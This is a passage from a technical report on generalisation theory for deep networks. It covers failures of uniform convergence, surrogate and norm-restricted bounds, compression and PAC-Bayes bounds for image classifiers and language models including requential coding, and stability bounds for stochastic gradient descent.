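Giving each classifier its own bound, as norm bounds do, doesn't help, because the bound for the classifier trained on $S$ must still hold on $S'$. Nagarajan and Kolter also examined the two main ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for a single deterministic classifier. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, one of them cannot give a bound below about 22 per cent in this example. The other, which includes the weight-perturbation proof described earlier, cannot give one much below 100 per cent. This result does not cover PAC-Bayes guarantees for randomised classifiers.

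The construction is unrealistic in that more data makes the classifier worse, because each training example adds noise to the weights. With 10,000 examples and the same $D$, its error rate would be about 11 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of giving the classifier the exact signal direction. If the classifier had to estimate that direction from the data, its error would fall with sample size as long as $D$ was large enough.

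### Two spheres and a ReLU network

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the standard way. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They used stochastic gradient descent to train a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on $n$ points, with $n$ between 4,096 and 65,536, until it classified 99 per cent of them with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$.

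Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Since the points are uniformly distributed on each sphere, the moved sample is as likely to be drawn as the original. The network misclassified essentially all of it, even at the largest sample sizes. Plots show that the decision boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should, but near a training point it bulges far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere, which is where the moved point lands. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but full of tiny, sample-specific irregularities, which hardly affect test error but make uniform convergence fail.

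The effect is sensitive to the set-up. With an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, worked out the reason for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared loss. If only the output unit has a bias, the network's output is a constant $c$ plus a part that grows in proportion to the length of the input. Suppose the target is $+1$ on the inner sphere and $-1$ on the outer. At an inner training point the output is 1, so the proportional part is $1-c$. Moving the point out to radius 1.1 gives

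$$c+1.1\,(1-c)=1.1-0.1c,$$

which has the correct, negative sign only if $c$ is above 11. The same calculation for an outer training point moved inwards requires $c$ to be above 10. The network therefore gets all the moved points wrong when $c$ is below 10, and all of them right when it is above 11. Between the two values it gets only the outer training points right after the move.

The ideal rule is $21-20r$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, so the ideal $c$ is 21. Bachmann and colleagues found that $c$ rises towards 21 as the sample grows, and that a larger initial scale for the output bias also raises it. Either change can remove the effect completely. A network of width 1,000 behaved the same way when they varied the bias. With an outer radius of 2, the two thresholds drop to 1 and 2, which fits the earlier observation that the problem disappears at that radius.

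Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs because only distance matters in the data, while the architecture relies mainly on direction, and that it doesn't directly extend to other datasets. This seems right about the spheres, and it weakens them as evidence about photographs. It doesn't affect the linear theorem, where Gaussian noise causes the failure and no output bias would remove it.

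### The failure is in the harmless direction

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far empirical and population risk can differ in either direction. A guarantee of good predictions only needs to rule out a classifier that does well on its sample and badly on new data. In the linear example the opposite happens, and the classifier does much worse on the flipped sample than on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. In their view, the example shows that uniform convergence can't be used to prove that a model is bad, but leaves open whether it can prove that one is good.

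Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to one-sided bounds. They argue that the existing techniques are all two-sided in effect, and that making them purely one-sided looks difficult.

A one-sided uniform bound exists over the functions that training finds, but it doesn't explain why they generalise. If every function in the class has a population risk below $\varepsilon$, then $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ is below $\varepsilon$ for all of them, whatever the sample. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that such a class exists for any procedure that reliably generalises. But choosing this class requires already knowing that the procedure generalises, which is what the bound was supposed to show.

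Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence would work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They set that case aside because networks can generalise without explicit regularisation. This leaves a gap in the negative result for anyone who wants to understand a particular network trained with weight decay.

### Analysing a simpler stand-in

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier that has only a few weights and makes no mistakes. Uniform convergence easily gives a good bound for that classifier, but training produced the one that still has the noise weights.

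Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this kind of substitution into a method. Let $h$ be the trained function and $g$ a simpler surrogate. Then

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)=\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[R(h)-R(g)\big]+\big[\hat R(g)-\hat R(h)\big].$$

We need uniform convergence only for the gap of $g$. If $g$ is the linear classifier without its noise weights, $h$ and $g$ both have zero training error, and the remaining term $R(h)-R(g)$ is the 0.004 per cent we calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

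Their own classification example is a discrete analogue of the linear one. Inputs are strings of, say, 40 bits, and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learner returns the correct rule, except that it mislabels the opposite of each training input, with every bit reversed, unless that opposite is also in the training set. With 1,000 examples its error rate is below one in a billion, but it mislabels the entire reversed sample. The surrogate drops the first $k$ bits of every training input and averages the learner's predictions over all the values those bits could have had. This spreads the mistakes over many more inputs, so the error on the reversed sample falls to about $2^{-k}$. With $k=20$, the resulting bound on the original learner's expected gap is about 0.7 per cent.

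Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with noisy labels and more weights than examples. The shortest weight vector that fits the data can then predict almost as well as the true rule, an effect known as *benign overfitting*. Two-sided uniform convergence fails for this solution too. Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It can't be computed in practice because the noise-free labels are unknown, but the proof only requires that it exist.

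The method rescues part of the original programme. Uniform convergence explains why the surrogate generalises, but a separate argument has to show that the trained function predicts about as well as the surrogate. That argument is a short calculation in these examples, though it could easily be the hard part for a deep network.

### Keeping only the functions that fit the sample

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro instead restrict the class to functions that have zero error on whichever sample was drawn, so the class isn't fixed in advance. This excludes the bad pairs, because the classifier trained on $S$ gets $S'$ wrong and so isn't in the class when $S'$ is the sample. Valiant's original theory already used this idea for problems without noise, and the sharper finite-class bound at the start of this report is an example of it.

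They test it on linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of junk features, each with a tiny variance. The labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$. The shortest interpolating solution spreads the label noise over the junk features, where it has almost no effect on new predictions, so the solution's population risk tends to $\sigma^2$. Since its training error is zero, its gap also tends to $\sigma^2$, and a successful bound must converge to the same value. The table gives the limits for three choices of class.

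| Functions covered | Largest gap in the limit |
|---|---|
| All weight vectors no longer than the shortest interpolating solution | Infinite |
| Everything the procedure returns on typical samples | At least $3\sigma^2$ |
| Interpolating solutions at most $\alpha$ times as long as the shortest | $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ |

The $3\sigma^2$ comes from another flipped sample. Reversing the junk features makes the predictor reproduce the negative of each label's noise. It then misses every label by twice the noise, for an average squared error of $4\sigma^2$ against a population risk of $\sigma^2$. (The first two limits are for two-sided gaps.)

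With $\alpha=1$, the last row gives exactly the right answer. It also covers solutions slightly longer than the shortest, which is useful because a real training run may not find the shortest one. At $\alpha=1.1$, for example, the risk is at most $1.21\sigma^2$. In this problem, a small norm and a perfect fit are enough together, but neither is enough alone.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. With high probability, every interpolating solution of length at most $B$ satisfies

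$$R(w)\le(1+\eta)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $\eta$ goes to zero as the sample grows. The leading constant of 1 is the achievement. When benign overfitting occurs, the shortest interpolating solution has a squared length of about $\sigma^2n/\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ (plus a part for the true rule that becomes negligible), so the bound tends to $\sigma^2$. A leading constant of 2 would give $2\sigma^2$, and the proof that noise does no lasting harm would fail. An earlier theorem of the same form, which covers far more general data, has a factor of $200{,}000\,(\ln n)^3$.

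This result clearly separates the role of training from that of capacity. The bound applies to every small-norm solution that fits the training data, regardless of the optimiser, and gradient descent started from zero finds such a solution. The theorem also covers other norms, and Koehler and colleagues use it to show that the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights can be benign too.

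The rescue doesn't work for Nagarajan and Kolter's own classifier. Deleting its *signal* weights and keeping only $w_2$ gives a classifier with training scores near 32, so it still labels every training example correctly, and its weight vector is shorter than before (about 179 instead of 190). But it does no better than chance on new inputs. Any bound that covers all classifiers with zero training error and norms no larger than the trained one's must therefore be at least 50 per cent in that problem.

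The question remains open for deep networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that the positive results all require either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem, and that tight bounds for modern architectures on real data are still missing. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why a version of their bound shouldn't hold well beyond Gaussian data, but their proof assumes that the data are Gaussian.

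### When a bound sees only the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result that extends beyond uniform convergence. It concerns linear regression with the minimum-norm interpolating solution, and covers any formula that bounds the excess risk (the risk above the best achievable) using only the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level. The formula must be valid for all distributions of a standard scale, and must not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample size increases by up to a factor of two. For any such formula, there are ordinary-looking distributions, with Gaussian inputs, on which the true excess risk falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ but, for most sample sizes, the formula stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

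The proof compares two sources of data. In one, the inputs are Gaussian vectors in so many dimensions that none ever repeats, and the shortest solution predicts well. In the other, all training and test data are drawn from a long, fixed list of such vectors. If the number of training draws equals the length of the list, about 37 per cent of the entries appear in the sample exactly once. The predictor fits the single noisy label at each of these entries, so its expected squared error there is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Its excess risk is therefore at least about $0.37\sigma^2$, however long the list.

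When an input appears several times, the shortest solution fits the average of its labels. If we merge the repeats in this way, a sample from the list looks like a sample from the source without repeats, apart from a small adjustment to the label noise, so the same predictors come out with the same probabilities. A formula that depends only on the predictor and the sample size can't differ between the two sources, so it has to be large for both.

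Koehler and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict their theorem. The formulas that Bartlett and Long rule out don't use the training error. With noisy labels, repeated inputs in a sample from the list have conflicting labels, so no predictor can reach zero training error and a bound restricted to perfect fits doesn't apply.

### When a bound sees the sample or the whole algorithm

Letting the bound depend on the entire sample isn't enough either, as the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues in the opening section shows. They also explain the obstacle with a short argument. Suppose that a valid bound were small whenever training returned exactly the right rule, whatever that rule was. We could then build a learner that returns, among all the functions that fit the sample, the one with the smallest bound. The right rule fits the sample, so the chosen function's bound would be at least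 as small, and its population risk would be small too. This learner would succeed for every rule in the class, which no learner can do when the class is too rich for the sample. For some rule, then, the bound must be large even though training has found that rule exactly.

The remaining option is bounds that use the complete training algorithm, which provides more information than a restricted class does. Gastpar and colleagues use arithmetic modulo a prime $q$ to show that these bounds face a trade-off. Inputs are lists of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$, and each rule multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by $q$. Any two different rules disagree on a fraction $1-1/q$ of all inputs. The learner has fewer than $d$ examples and is built to return a rule from a certain preferred family whenever one fits the sample.

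With $q=11$, the learner's error rate is zero if it has found the true rule and 91 per cent if it hasn't. A sample that fits a preferred rule may equally well have come from a rule outside the family. Averaged over rules and samples, any estimate of the error rate is off by 45 points or more at least 40 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss between the two possible values. This holds even if the person making the estimate knows the algorithm completely.

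These problems are artificial, though some neural networks can represent such rules and, for $q=2$, a few specially designed ones can learn some of them by gradient descent. The reason for the failure is more general. A learner succeeds with little data because its inductive bias suits the problem, and there may be too little data to check whether it does. Gastpar and colleagues therefore want every bound for overparameterised models to come with a statement of which distributions it is meant to be tight for, or which rules the algorithm cannot learn. Koehler and colleagues' theorem does the former by assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear rule. For photographs, nobody has yet written down an equally precise assumption about how labels depend on images.

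## Do compression bounds need to know the optimiser?

The description-length bound on the generalisation gap has three inputs: the length of the model's code, the number of training examples and the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Take the 60,000 MNIST training images and $\delta=0.05$. For a model that fits in 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\cdot 60{,}000}}=0.215,$$

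or 21.5 percentage points. The digit classifier in the VC example has 665,089 weights. At 32 bits each they take up 21.3 million bits, and the same formula gives 11.1, or 1,110 points. To bring that below 100 points, one would have to squeeze the weights into about 173,000 bits, roughly a quarter of a bit per weight.

A compression bound can be valid without any knowledge of the optimiser, because its formula doesn't depend on how the model was found. However, it is hard to find a short enough code for a real network. The shortest codes so far for language models come from a method that runs the training rule inside the decoder.

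### From noisy weights to compressed files

Dziugaite and Roy placed a Gaussian distribution over weights around a trained network instead of writing the network to a file. They then ran gradient descent again to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting the centre of the distribution and the amount of noise on each weight. A weight adds little to the bound if it can vary a lot without harming the predictions. For their network of 600 hidden units, the divergence from the prior was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, compared with 15 million bits for the raw weights.

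Centring the prior on the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data, helped tighten the bound. So did using a version of the PAC-Bayes inequality that is tighter when the error is small. That version gives the 16.1 per cent mentioned earlier, whereas the square-root formula would give about 24 per cent. Across six architectures, the bounds on true labels ranged from 16 to 22 per cent, while bounds from held-out images were around 3 per cent. The guarantee covers a network that redraws its weights at random for every prediction.

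Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, called this work "very creative" but thought it gave little insight into which properties of networks are favourable. They wanted to derive compressibility from something measurable. Suppose that a simpler network $g$, with $q$ parameters that can each take $r$ values, reproduces the scores of the trained network $f$ to within $\gamma$ on every training example. Then, with high probability,

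$$R(g)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right).$$

They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier with margin $\gamma$, whose weight vector $c$ and inputs all have length 1. With probability $8c_i^2/\gamma^2$, they replace weight $c_i$ with $\gamma^2/(8c_i)$, and otherwise they set it to zero. This keeps each weight the same on average, and changes the score on any given input with a standard deviation of at most $\gamma/\sqrt8$, about a third of the margin. On average, only $8/\gamma^2$ weights are nonzero afterwards. For a margin of 0.1 that is 800 weights, whether the classifier started with a thousand or a billion.

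The obstacle for deep networks is that an error made in compressing one layer might grow in later ones. The norm bounds assume the worst case, growth by the product of the spectral norms. Arora and colleagues injected noise 10 per cent the size of a layer's input into the layers of a 19-layer image classifier, and found that it shrank rapidly on its way to the output. They could therefore compress each layer much more than the worst case would allow. Their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than the earlier norm bounds, but still vacuous even on MNIST.

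The theorem applies to the compressed network $g$, not to the original network $f$. The two networks agree on the training images, but the proof does not show that they agree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the guarantee to the original network.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used existing compression software. The software deletes most of the weights, records the positions of the rest and rounds their values to a short list. The rounded weights are still more precise than the predictions require, so Zhou and colleagues added noise to them and subtracted the bits that the noise made irrelevant from the compressed size. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which applies to the pruned, rounded and noisy network.

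Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a training procedure overfits badly on average, its output must have high entropy, so no code can give its networks short descriptions on average. In their experiments, networks that overfitted more also took more bits to describe. Compressibility is therefore more than a convenient sufficient condition for generalisation. But they leave open which properties of deep networks make such sparse compression possible.

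By 2022 the bounds on image classifiers had become fairly tight. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* restricts training to a random subspace of the weights. The weights are $\theta_0+Pw$, where a random seed fixes both the starting point $\theta_0$ and the matrix $P$, and training adjusts only the few thousand numbers in $w$. After rounding, only $w$ has to be encoded. For a network with millions of weights, the resulting bound on CIFAR-10 error is 16.6 per cent, and it holds with at least 95 per cent probability. The bound applies to the rounded network trained in the subspace, which makes more mistakes than an ordinary network would.

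### Language models, one token at a time

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) applies a similar method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It combines a random subspace with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to low rank. The table gives upper limits for models trained on chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). A top-100 error means the correct next token was not among the model's hundred best guesses.

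| Version of GPT-2 | Next-token error (%) | Top-100 error (%) | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in a random subspace | 96.17 | 58.72 | 12.09 |
| Random subspace only | 97.40 | 76.11 | 14.68 |
| LoRA only | 100 | 65.19 | 12.90 |
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 | 65.37 |
| Random guessing | 99.99 | 99.80 | 15.62 |

The best version is provably better than guessing, but it is compressed so severely that the text it generates is close to gibberish.

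Part of the problem is that a whole chunk counts as a single example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts every token instead, which makes $n$ far larger and allows a much longer code. Ordinary rounding of the weights then compresses the model enough, and the GPT-2 model with the best bounds writes visibly more coherent and grammatical text.

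Tokens in a document are not independent, so the theorem has to change too. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* limits the expected loss on the next token given the text that precedes it. Strictly, this is a guarantee about fresh continuations of the contexts in the training data, and not about new documents. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a training set of $D$ tokens, it has the form

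$$R\le\hat R+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L\ln2}{D},$$

where $L$ is the code length in bits and $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens. The guarantee covers a slightly smoothed model, which mixes its predictions with a small amount of random guessing so that no single token can have an unlimited loss.

"Compute-optimal" refers to a rule of thumb for spending a fixed amount of computation well, which is to train a model of $N$ parameters on about $20N$ tokens. The certified models had their weights rounded to 4 bits. Then $L=4N$ and $C=4\ln2/20=0.139$ at every size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the penalty is about 2.0 nats per token even before the $\Sigma$ term. (A nat is 1.44 bits, and guessing costs 10.8 nats.)

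A code with a fixed number of bits per weight can't show that larger models store less information relative to their data, because $L/D$ never changes. The paper argued that larger models do store relatively less, but it had to rely on an estimate of the information in the model that doesn't correspond to an actual code.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a code. It starts from an older idea, prequential coding, in which the sender transmits the training data, compressed using the model as it learns, and the receiver repeats the training. The receiver recovers the model without being sent its weights, but the message has to specify every unpredictable detail of the data, including details the model never learns. For a language model of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential message was longer than the uncompressed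 weights.

Requential coding removes the real data from the message. The *student*, which is the model to be compressed, trains on text it generates itself. A *teacher* model, usually trained on real data, chooses which of that text the student trains on.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's initial weights, its update rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed.
2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches. The receiver can reproduce any of them from the seed.
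3. The teacher accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted batch look exactly like a random sample from the teacher.
4. The sender records the number of that candidate.
5. Both sides train their copy of the student on the accepted batch, and the process repeats.

At the end, the list of numbers is the student's code. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor any real text.

The code is short because the teacher has to pass over many candidates only where it disagrees with the student. If the teacher considers a batch 100 times as likely as the student does, finding it takes on the order of 100 candidates, and the number of the winner takes about $\log_2 100=6.6$ bits. If the two models agree, the teacher can accept the first candidate, which costs a few bits however long and unpredictable the batch is. On average, step $t$ costs little more than the divergence between the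 teacher's distribution $Q_t$ and the student's distribution $P_t$, so with divergences in bits,

$$L\approx\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

This also suggests why the generalisation bound holds. The student learns about real text only through those messages, so if they are short, it can't have memorised much.

Qiu and colleagues estimated the length of the messages without producing them. A generalisation bound requires only that the code exists, and producing the messages would be impractical for large batches because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. They instead drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training data, and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. A proof in their appendix bounds the difference between the summed divergences and the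 length of a real message, which they put below 1 per cent for a model of 100 million parameters.

The choice of teacher affects the code length. The simplest teacher has the same architecture and settings as the student, which keeps the two close. Qiu and colleagues also average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the code doesn't use bits to track random fluctuations. Periodically, they reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it on real data until it regains its earlier loss. The new teacher performs as well as the old one, but its predictions are usually closer to the student's.

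### What the shorter codes show

For compute-optimal language models, the code uses about 1 bit per parameter. At exactly 1 bit, the penalty worked out above would fall from 2.0 nats to about 0.64. The code's bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assume that rounding doesn't harm the model's predictions. They tested models of up to a billion parameters.

The bound also improves with model size. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter falls as a power of the parameter count, so $C$ falls too. If this trend continued indefinitely, the certified gap would shrink to zero. On web text split into 96 kinds of character, the certified gap for a compute-optimal model of 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats per character. With this text fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound on expected loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model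 grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss and found that the larger ones had shorter codes, even in absolute terms. A larger student model learns more from each batch, so it needs fewer messages to reach that loss. Part of the advantage comes from computation, since the receiver has to run the larger model to decode the messages.

When the teacher made repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens of real data, while the student kept training on its own selected text, the training loss kept falling but the complexity penalty rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. Qiu and colleagues present this as a prediction of overfitting. That evidence is weakened because the code can only get longer as training continues, and they acknowledge that it still includes information the student has since forgotten. Some of the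 rise would therefore occur even if the model stopped memorising.

### How the optimiser gets back in

To decode a requential message, the receiver has to train the student, so the decoder includes the update rule, step size, batch size and initial weights. If stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam, the same message produces a different network. As a prior, the code gives more probability to networks that this training procedure can reach with less guidance.

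The theorem still holds for any decoder fixed before seeing the data. If someone tries 1,000 configurations and picks the best, recording the choice adds only 10 bits to the description. So a compression bound doesn't have to include the optimiser, but including it can make the bound much tighter.

In theory, the same weights give the same bound however they were found, because the shortest possible code depends only on the decoder and the final weights. But nobody can compute that code. The short code we know is a record of one training run, and someone who received identical weights without the record would have to compress them by rounding instead.

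The guarantee covers the student, whereas an ordinary language model trained on real text is the teacher. One can distil that model into a student and prove a bound for the student, but the student is an imperfect copy, just as a rounded network is. The code uses the optimiser but doesn't explain what the optimiser does, since one obtains the divergences by running the training and measuring them. Qiu and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, so these don't show whether another optimiser would reach the same loss with a shorter code.

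### Certifying only the fine-tuning

Another way to shorten a code is to describe only the last stage of training. If the base model was fixed without using the sample, it can be part of the decoder, and its billions of weights add nothing to the code's length.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this for a common method of improving reasoning, in which a language model answers a problem and receives a reward if an automatic checker accepts the answer. The complication is that the model's answers are random. They handle it by drawing the random numbers in advance, adding them to the scores of the possible next tokens and always taking the highest total. This produces the same distribution of answers, but now the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. With $n$ training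 prompts, $k$ sampled answers to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is at least the average training reward minus

$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+2\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 200-bit update, 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each and $\delta=0.05$, the deduction is 9.6 percentage points.

An ordinary fine-tuning update is far too long for this, so Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher without limiting its size. They then train a student to imitate the teacher, using a version of LoRA that can reduce the whole update to as little as one adjustable number. Finally, they round the result. The student keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard LoRA, and its update is on average 14,796 times as compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 per cent above the base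 model's and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned model's.

Their theorem places no condition on the training procedure, so they use a large teacher that never appears in the bound. But the procedure still affected the bounds. When they trained the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, training rewards were lower than with the full pipeline, whose bounds were 15 per cent tighter.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the same approach to models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. When so few numbers are adjusted, the information needed to decode them can take up most of the file. In one configuration, a 32-layer safety model has one adjustable number per layer. Each number is rounded to 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits, but each layer also stores a 16-bit scale for converting the rounded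 number back, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale among all the layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

With 10,000 labelled examples, the description-length formula (including a few bits to mark where the code ends) would limit the gap to 14.4 points for the longer file and 5.7 for the shorter. The shared scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of five safety models, four benchmarks and two measures of error. Lamb and colleagues also found that how tight the bound was depended more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the base model.

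Both sets of guarantees require the base model to be independent of the training sample. If the base model's developers had already trained it on the problems or labelled conversations in that sample, the proofs would not apply.

### Does a short code explain generalisation?

Wilson, who co-authored several of these bounds, thinks they already explain most of what people find mysterious about deep learning. Wilson's central idea is a *soft inductive bias*, which lets the model express anything but prefers simpler solutions among those that fit. One example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{15}$, where the penalty on each coefficient increases with the power. The fit is nearly straight when the data lie on a straight line, and uses higher powers as needed when the data are more complicated. On three test problems, this model did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial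 of the same degree at every sample size.

A similar polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ can fit noise perfectly and still give reasonable predictions on structured data. On this view, the random-label experiments show only that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure the wrong thing. A network has a short code and a useful bound if it was trained on real labels, but not if it memorised random ones. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization".

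This is a good answer to how a network with millions of weights can be simple. It leaves open why training produces a network with a short code, when the same architecture has many solutions that fit equally well but need long codes. Dziugaite and Roy raised this problem in 2017, writing that explaining the success of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) might require showing that the structure behind their bounds "necessarily arises from performing SGD under natural conditions".

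Wilson answers with a version of the volume hypothesis, in which the volume of flat, compressible solutions grows faster than the volume of bad ones as a network grows. An optimiser would therefore have to be "actively adversarial" to miss the flat solutions. Wilson cites the guess-and-check experiments of 2023 as evidence that the biases of stochastic optimisers are helpful but unnecessary.

Peleg and Hein's later experiments weaken that evidence because gradient descent did better than random search from standard initial weights, though the networks found by random search still did far better than chance. Liu and colleagues also showed that an ordinary optimiser can reach a solution that generalises poorly if it starts from adversarial weights, in their case ones trained to memorise. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible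 solutions.

### An audit of the tight bound

Zhang and Louis raise a different objection, that a bound can be numerically tight for the wrong reason. The 2022 bound on image classifiers is the sum of the compressed network's training error and a complexity term, and Zhang and Louis measured how each part changed with the number of training images.

The compressed network's training error was large and grew with sample size until it was close to the test error. An ordinary network of this kind fits its training images almost perfectly, so most of the bound's value came from mistakes the compression introduced. The divergence that measures complexity hardly changed with sample size on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of trained coordinates from 3,500 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10 didn't alter the pattern. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound arguably measures the quality of the compression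 scheme rather than explaining why the original network generalises.

The complexity term still shrinks as the data grow, even though the divergence stays flat, because the bound divides the divergence by the sample size. A flat divergence is also unsurprising if training adjusts a fixed number of coordinates, since they would take a similar number of bits each time. But it makes the complexity term shrink at the same rate on every dataset, so it can't explain why test error falls faster on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

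The finding about training error is more serious for the claim to explain deep learning. A model with a few thousand parameters can't fit tens of thousands of images perfectly, so its training error rises towards its test error as the sample grows. Classical theory already predicts this for small models. The puzzle was why a network generalises even when it fits every training image, but the certified network doesn't fit them all.

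Wilson responds to the general complaint that tight bounds describe unrealistic compressed models. Wilson argues that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that being able to compress a large network this far is informative about why it generalises. Wilson adds that the newer bounds for language models don't need such drastic compression. These arguments defend the bounds as guarantees about useful models, but they don't address Zhang and Louis's report that the remaining loss of accuracy makes up most of the bound.

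Requential coding does better on the complexity term because its code length grows with training and depends on the data. After 5 billion tokens, students trained on random strings or trivial repetition had learned very little by this measure, those trained on images much more, and those trained on text the most. The student's loss also stays close to the teacher's, so the bound isn't obtained by badly degrading the model.

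However, compute-optimal language models have 20 training tokens per parameter and are trained on each token about once. Their losses on training text and new text are close, so a bound has little overfitting to rule out. An image classifier with far more weights than examples and no training errors is a harder case, but the 16.6 per cent bound on CIFAR-10 applies to a compressed substitute for such a network.

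## What do bounds that follow the training run achieve?

A requential code includes the training rule only because the receiver needs it to decode the model. Other bounds take the training procedure as a premise of the theorem. Some of these limit how much the trained model depends on any single example. Others limit how much information the weights contain about the whole sample, or where the weights move during training.

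### Algorithmic stability

A training procedure is *uniformly stable* with constant $\varepsilon$ if replacing one training example changes the trained model's expected loss, averaged over the procedure's own randomness, by at most $\varepsilon$ for every sample and every test point. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected generalisation gap is also at most $\varepsilon$. In the opening example of 1,000 cat and dog photographs, the proof compares training with a given photograph in the sample to training with a fresh photograph in its place. In the first run, the model's loss on the original photograph is part of the empirical risk. In the second run, that photograph is new to the model, so the expected loss on it is the population risk. The two runs differ in one example, so the two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on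 average.

The proof does not involve a class of functions. Zhao points out that we need to control only the output that the algorithm selects. We still have to find $\varepsilon$ for a real procedure.

Hardt and colleagues do this for stochastic gradient descent. They first assume that the loss is a convex function of the weights, with slope at most $L$, and that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Run training on two samples that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. At each step there are two possibilities:

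- With probability $1-1/n$, both runs use the same example. For a convex loss and a step size of at most $2/\beta$, the step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart.
- With probability $1/n$, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most the step size $\alpha_t$ times $L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$.

The expected distance after $T$ steps is therefore at most $(2L/n)\sum_t\alpha_t$. Multiplying by the slope $L$ turns distance into loss:

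$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t .$$

With $L=1$, a step size of 0.01, a batch size of 1 and $n=60{,}000$, one pass through the data takes 60,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 600 and the bound is 0.02. After 100 passes the bound is 2, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Weight decay can remove this dependence on training time. If it gives the loss an upward curvature of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, each step brings the two runs closer together and the bound becomes $2L^2/(\gamma n)$. For $\gamma=0.01$, this is 0.0033 however long training lasts.

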